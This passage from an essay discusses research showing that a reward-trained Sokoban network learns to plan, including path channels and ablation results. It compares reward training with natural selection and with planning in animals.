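The plans therefore helped control what the network did. They also appeared during training at about the time the network began to solve more puzzles if given extra time before its first move.

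This evidence is weakest on evaluation. Bush and colleagues relied mostly on individual examples to show that the network judged a route and rejected it, and an observer might see a judgement where only the activity changed. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how another network of the same design makes its plans. Certain groups of units, called path channels, each represent movement in one direction. Connections between them extend a route from one square to the next, so they encode how a move changes the position of a box. Taufeeque and colleagues regard this as part of a learned model of the game.

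When a route runs into a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. Removing the stored activity of the 59 path channels caused a 57.6% drop in the share of puzzles solved, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and connections in four more networks they had trained separately.

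This is planning in the sense that the network uses a model to predict and compare outcomes, although it compares routes by having them compete, without calculating how good each one is. This result covers only one kind of puzzle. Bush and colleagues also found signs of plans in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

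*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists similar signs of planning for agents trained by reward. For example, the agent's internal states should predict several future steps, not only the next action, and the agent should revise its plan when the route is blocked or worse than another. Some other signs depend on the design of the Sokoban network. One is that a probe can read the plan one small area at a time, which might not be true of a planner without a map-like layout.

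### Reward training and natural selection

Reward training, like natural selection, keeps changes that lead to success without anyone specifying how the agent should choose its actions. The Sokoban network is therefore the best evidence so far that selecting only for success can produce planning. The simulated evolution experiments either supplied a planner or produced something simpler, and the tool experiments don't establish how the apes and ravens made their choices.

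But reward training uses better information than natural selection does. It usually calculates which small change to each connection in a network would make the rewarded actions more likely, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they help. Training can also credit individual moves, partly by predicting how much reward will follow from each position, much as Lind's model assigns a value to the token. Selection acts only on overall success. In the river-crossing task, an animal that carried a stone to the river and then stepped on a trap scored zero, the same as one that never found a stone.

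The Sokoban network also faced no penalty for planning, since its designers fixed its size and number of rounds of computation and deducted nothing from its reward for either. An animal, by contrast, has to feed its brain, and in Minoya's simulation even a small penalty kept planning limits short when puzzles were easy. To find out whether blind mutation could produce a similar planner, researchers could evolve a Sokoban network's connections instead of training them, penalize it for each round of computation, and look for plans with the same probes.

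Natural selection may not have had to build planners directly. Many animals learn from reward during their lives, and a brain with a suitable layout might learn to plan as the Sokoban network did. Selection would then have had to produce the layout and the ability to learn, and each animal would have learned to plan from its own successes and failures.
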